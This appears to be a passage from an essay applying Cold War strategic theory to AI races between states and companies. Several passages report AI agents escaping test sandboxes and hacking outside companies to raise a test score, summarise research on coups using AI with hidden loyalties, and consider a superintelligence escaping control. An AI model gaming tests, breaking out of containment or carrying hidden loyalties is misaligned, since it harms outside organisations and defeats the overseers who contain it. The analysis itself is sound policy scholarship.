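Pruet and his colleagues, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, use the assumption without defending it. Their main scenario has two nations. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the other, which is permanently behind, can attack the leader's AI or wait. The weaker nation has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive suddenly. This is a useful simplification of the commitment problem, but it omits OpenAI, which would help decide whether the leading nation raced.

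Other parts of the same paper fit Allison's view better. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that the military effect of AI would depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorbed it. Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring a country's "compute mobilization latency", the time from a political decision to use its computing power for a national purpose until that power is available. Suppose one government can direct 1 of its country's 10 units of computing power at once and the other 9 after six months, while its rival can direct all of its 4 units within a week. The rival would have more computing power available for most of a month-long crisis, but less in a contest that lasts for years.

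*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is one of the few works to argue for treating the state as the actor even though companies lead. Its reasons are that the American government already buys AI for military use, that the government may become more closely involved with the companies, and that outsiders may see a company's capabilities as an extension of its state's. The first reason is weak because the military purchases are small compared with private investment. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won military awards of up to $200 million each. Together these come to less than 1 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024, which Segal puts at more than $109 billion in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

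The point about outsiders is much stronger. If an American company came close to superintelligence, Beijing would feel threatened whoever owned the company, because Washington might seize it or buy its services. It is therefore fairly safe to treat the United States as one actor when asking whom its rivals will fear, but less safe when asking what it can promise. If Washington agreed to a limit on AI training, and each of six American companies independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all six did so would be only about 74 per cent (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). A government that cannot ensure its companies comply has a commitment problem even if it is sincere.

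### Companies that bargain with governments

Segal calls the leading AI laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". They understand the technology better than the officials who might regulate it, and they could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or censorship. He contrasts the $109 billion of private investment with the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. That comparison understates the government's resources because it leaves out defence, and the Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. Still, the companies build the best models.

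*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) takes a similar view of companies in general. It draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. The paper treats multinational companies as pursuing their interests in world politics much as states do. Neorealists left such companies out because none could defend itself against a great power.

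A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 gave some support to both sides of this debate. They disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company could refuse its own government, which no missile manufacturer did during the Cuban crisis, but the government could punish it for refusing. The state also seems not to have acted as a unit, since it declared Anthropic a risk while its forces were relying on Anthropic's Claude for military operations in Iran.

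Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff at both companies signed the letter because they thought officials were playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. If three companies could supply what the Pentagon wants and each independently had a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, the Pentagon would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78). Companies have to coordinate to resist a stronger party, as do the states that Wohlforth thought would fail to balance against the United States.

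The White House then settled for promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that companies with the most advanced models are to monitor the models' capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

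The accord looks more like a weak treaty than an order from a government to its subjects. The Baruch Plan at least provided for an inspector that the inspected parties did not choose. Washington has not shown that it can control its AI companies, but the accord is poor evidence that they are too strong to regulate. Trump had resisted new AI rules anyway, and the government has not really tried to control the companies.

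China may come closer to being a single actor. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands Chinese technology firms, although their interests do not always match its own. He regards this stable relationship as an advantage for China. American strategists should still be careful about treating China as a single actor. Robert Jervis, whose work was on Zwetsloot's syllabus, warned in 1976 that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. The Chinese speakers at the Hong Kong forum did not all emphasise the same things.

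### Staff who wanted a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By the following day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 and names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

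*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a request from frontier lab employees that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason for the request was that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The statement shows that companies contain people who want something different from what their companies are doing, which is Allison's point. But if competition prevents even a company's chief scientist from slowing it down, an outsider can predict a good deal about the company without knowing what its scientists want. The signatories had in effect made this argument, which is Waltz's, about themselves. Their account may be a little too convenient, because people also say "competition forces us" to avoid blame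 for a choice.

### A state that needs fewer people

The opposite danger is that AI will make states more unified than they should be. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who seizes power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems could do this work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might seize power with almost no human help.

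The Forethought researchers described three ways this could happen. A leader might openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody might secretly build a loyalty into systems that the army or the government later relies on. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover, design weapons and break into computer networks. The researchers' proposed remedies included rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

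A coup that needs more people is more likely to be exposed by one of them. If it needs the help of 50 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). With only five officers, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. Thousands of copies of one AI system would not provide the same protection, because copies with the same hidden loyalty would probably all obey.

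The organisations and quarrelling officials that Allison described made it hard for a leader to carry out terrible policies as well as sensible ones. By removing them, AI could make the assumption of a unitary actor more realistic. Bostrom had noted that people who seize power together must fear one another, and this fear, which also restrains them, would weaken as the group became smaller.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about an American race for superintelligence. A system strong enough to dominate other countries would give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, and a race would encourage them to develop it quickly and in secret. An analyst who models the United States as a single player cannot account for who would run the country after it won.

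### Agents that nobody ordered to attack

The AI project fits the assumption no better than the state does. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this on their own to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

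In the 2013 racing model, a team chooses its level of safety and everyone bears the consequences. OpenAI had chosen a locked environment, but the lock failed. An outsider who inferred OpenAI's intentions from the attack would have been wrong, because no one at the company had decided to attack anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training and that AI development might have to slow down so that society could adapt. A model that fixes each player's preferences at the start can't account for a player who changes his mind partway through.

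The assumption might also be built into the AI systems that advise governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI programmed to expect rational actors might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

### Competition with no second round

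Waltz's theory did not require governments to be rational, because he thought competition would reward sensible policies and lead other governments to copy them. Defenders of AI strategy could similarly argue that companies and governments may make muddled decisions, but those that do will fall behind.

The argument depends on repeated contests. If a reckless strategy has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each contest and a 10 per cent chance of ruining the player who uses it, that player has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty contests (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), so few reckless players would remain. In a single contest, however, the reckless player will probably succeed and look wise. If caution also slows a player down, as in the racing model, a single contest may even favour the reckless.

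A race for a permanent advantage would be a contest of this kind. It would have only a few players, and if one of them created a singleton, no wiser rival could overtake it later. Waltz's defence therefore fails for the most important decision in these scenarios.

It does better before that point. AI companies release new models several times a year and can lose customers quickly, so they have many chances to learn what sells. They have also had survivable accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The accord of September 2026 then included a promise that models would not break into systems in unintended ways. This is roughly what Waltz meant by socialisation, although the promise was a single voluntary clause and came only after failures at three companies. Learning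 to sell coding assistants safely also may not teach a company what to do with superintelligence.

Selection is very strong in one setting, the training of the AI itself. Developers can run a system through an enormous number of trials and reinforce whatever earns a higher score. The result may be much closer to a single-minded maximiser than any government has been, but what it maximises depends on how its developers score it. This can go wrong, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test.

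### Two powers, or too many to count

Counting poles requires telling the powers apart and comparing their strength. Segal compares countries and calls the AI world "currently bipolar", without explaining why countries are the right thing to count. By his own figures, the world looks bipolar if one counts models and almost unipolar if one counts chips. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe 3. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15 per cent. China also trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers. If AI laboratories are geopolitical actors in their own right, as Segal also believes, there are more than two powers on any measure.

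Rendall and colleagues argue that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. AI capabilities are also less separate than missiles, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Two countries can then have the same model, and the country it was stolen from may not know.

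Waltz preferred a world of two great powers to one of several, partly because each of the two would know where the danger came from and how strong it was. If neither side can measure the other's AI, a bipolar world has the same uncertainty that he disliked among several powers.

Fearon's argument explains the danger. In the earlier dispute over territory worth 100 units, war would cost each side 20. If both sides agree on who is likely to win, they can find a division that leaves both better off than war. But suppose each overrates its own AI and puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent. Each then expects 75 − 20 = 55 units from fighting and will not settle for less. There are only 100 units to divide, so they fight, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

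Arms control has the same difficulty. When Schelling worked out how many hidden missiles would make cheating worthwhile, he could treat one missile as equivalent to another. Pruet and his colleagues suggest a rough substitute for a missile count called "national inference compute", the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. It would help with chips in known data centres, but somebody would still have to judge quality, and a better algorithm could suddenly change the figure.

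Rendall and his colleagues also raise the possibility that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it controlled. Counting countries cannot capture such a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top itself.

### Stable, but for whom?

Cold War theorists mostly judged an arrangement by its stability, which usually meant whether it avoided a great war. This was a sensible shortcut, given how destructive a nuclear war would have been. Katzke and Futerman cite the 1990 American-Soviet joint statement, which defined stability more narrowly as removing incentives for a nuclear first strike and prioritized weapons that could survive one.

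Hendrycks and colleagues adopted this standard with little argument. They worry that AI could rupture the balance of power, and they modelled their deterrence scheme on nuclear deterrence. Pruet and his colleagues defend the standard briefly, arguing that prosperity and well-being depend on a stable peace. They also give a good example of what could upset that peace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and expects to use them for decades. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the world would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve went on its first patrol. That could make the submarines easy to find, and they would then not deter a first strike.

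So stability should remain a goal, but not the only one. Bostrom saw in 2005 that a singleton might be bad and might last forever, and permanence is the worst feature of a bad singleton. Suppose a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. If AI surveillance cuts that chance to 0.02 per cent, the average becomes 5,000 years. A neorealist who cared only about war between great powers would judge this tyranny a complete success.

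Some AI writers have argued openly for judging outcomes by more than peace. Katzke and Futerman count the end of liberal democracy as one of the three dangers of a race, alongside war and loss of control, and the Forethought study is about a disaster that need not involve another country. If liberty matters as well as peace, competition among several powers may be worth some extra risk of war, because people can still escape from one power to another. Cold War theory offers little help with the moral question of how much risk to accept.

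### A motive that means different things

Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive, because a state must survive to pursue any other goal. Katzke and Futerman adopt this view from Jervis under the name of defensive realism, in which states seek security rather than conquest. They conclude from it that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Axios called the same sort of race between companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

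The difference comes from what a player gains by racing alone. In the made-up figures below, a player that mainly wants to survive gets 2 from racing alone, because the lone racer may be attacked or lose control of its AI. A player that mainly wants to win gets 4.

| The other player | Hold back | Race, to survive | Race, to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | 1 |

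If the other player holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to either kind of player. For the player that wants to survive, racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above 0.5. Inspections could be enough to stop this race if they make each side confident that the other will hold back. For the player that wants to win, racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which is always more than 3*q*. Only a penalty or a reward could change that player's choice, so inspections alone would not.

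Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful when the leading projects belong to companies that sell AI to the public. Pruet and his colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI could make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders saw almost nothing.

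Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that commercial AI follows market demand, shareholder value and quarterly earnings, whereas state AI is a tool for "survival and dominance". Those two motives should be treated separately, because a state can accept an equal if it wants to survive but not if it wants to dominate. Rendall and his colleagues observe that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which is hard to explain if every well-informed state sees the race as a matter of survival. Either Beijing does not share American strategists' beliefs about superintelligence, or it is more worried about other things.

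Even if companies and countries all want to survive, they need different things to do so. An AI company that stopped training for a year might lose its customers, investors and best researchers, with little effect on the country it is based in. The desire to survive can therefore give a government a reason to slow the race down and its companies a reason to keep going.
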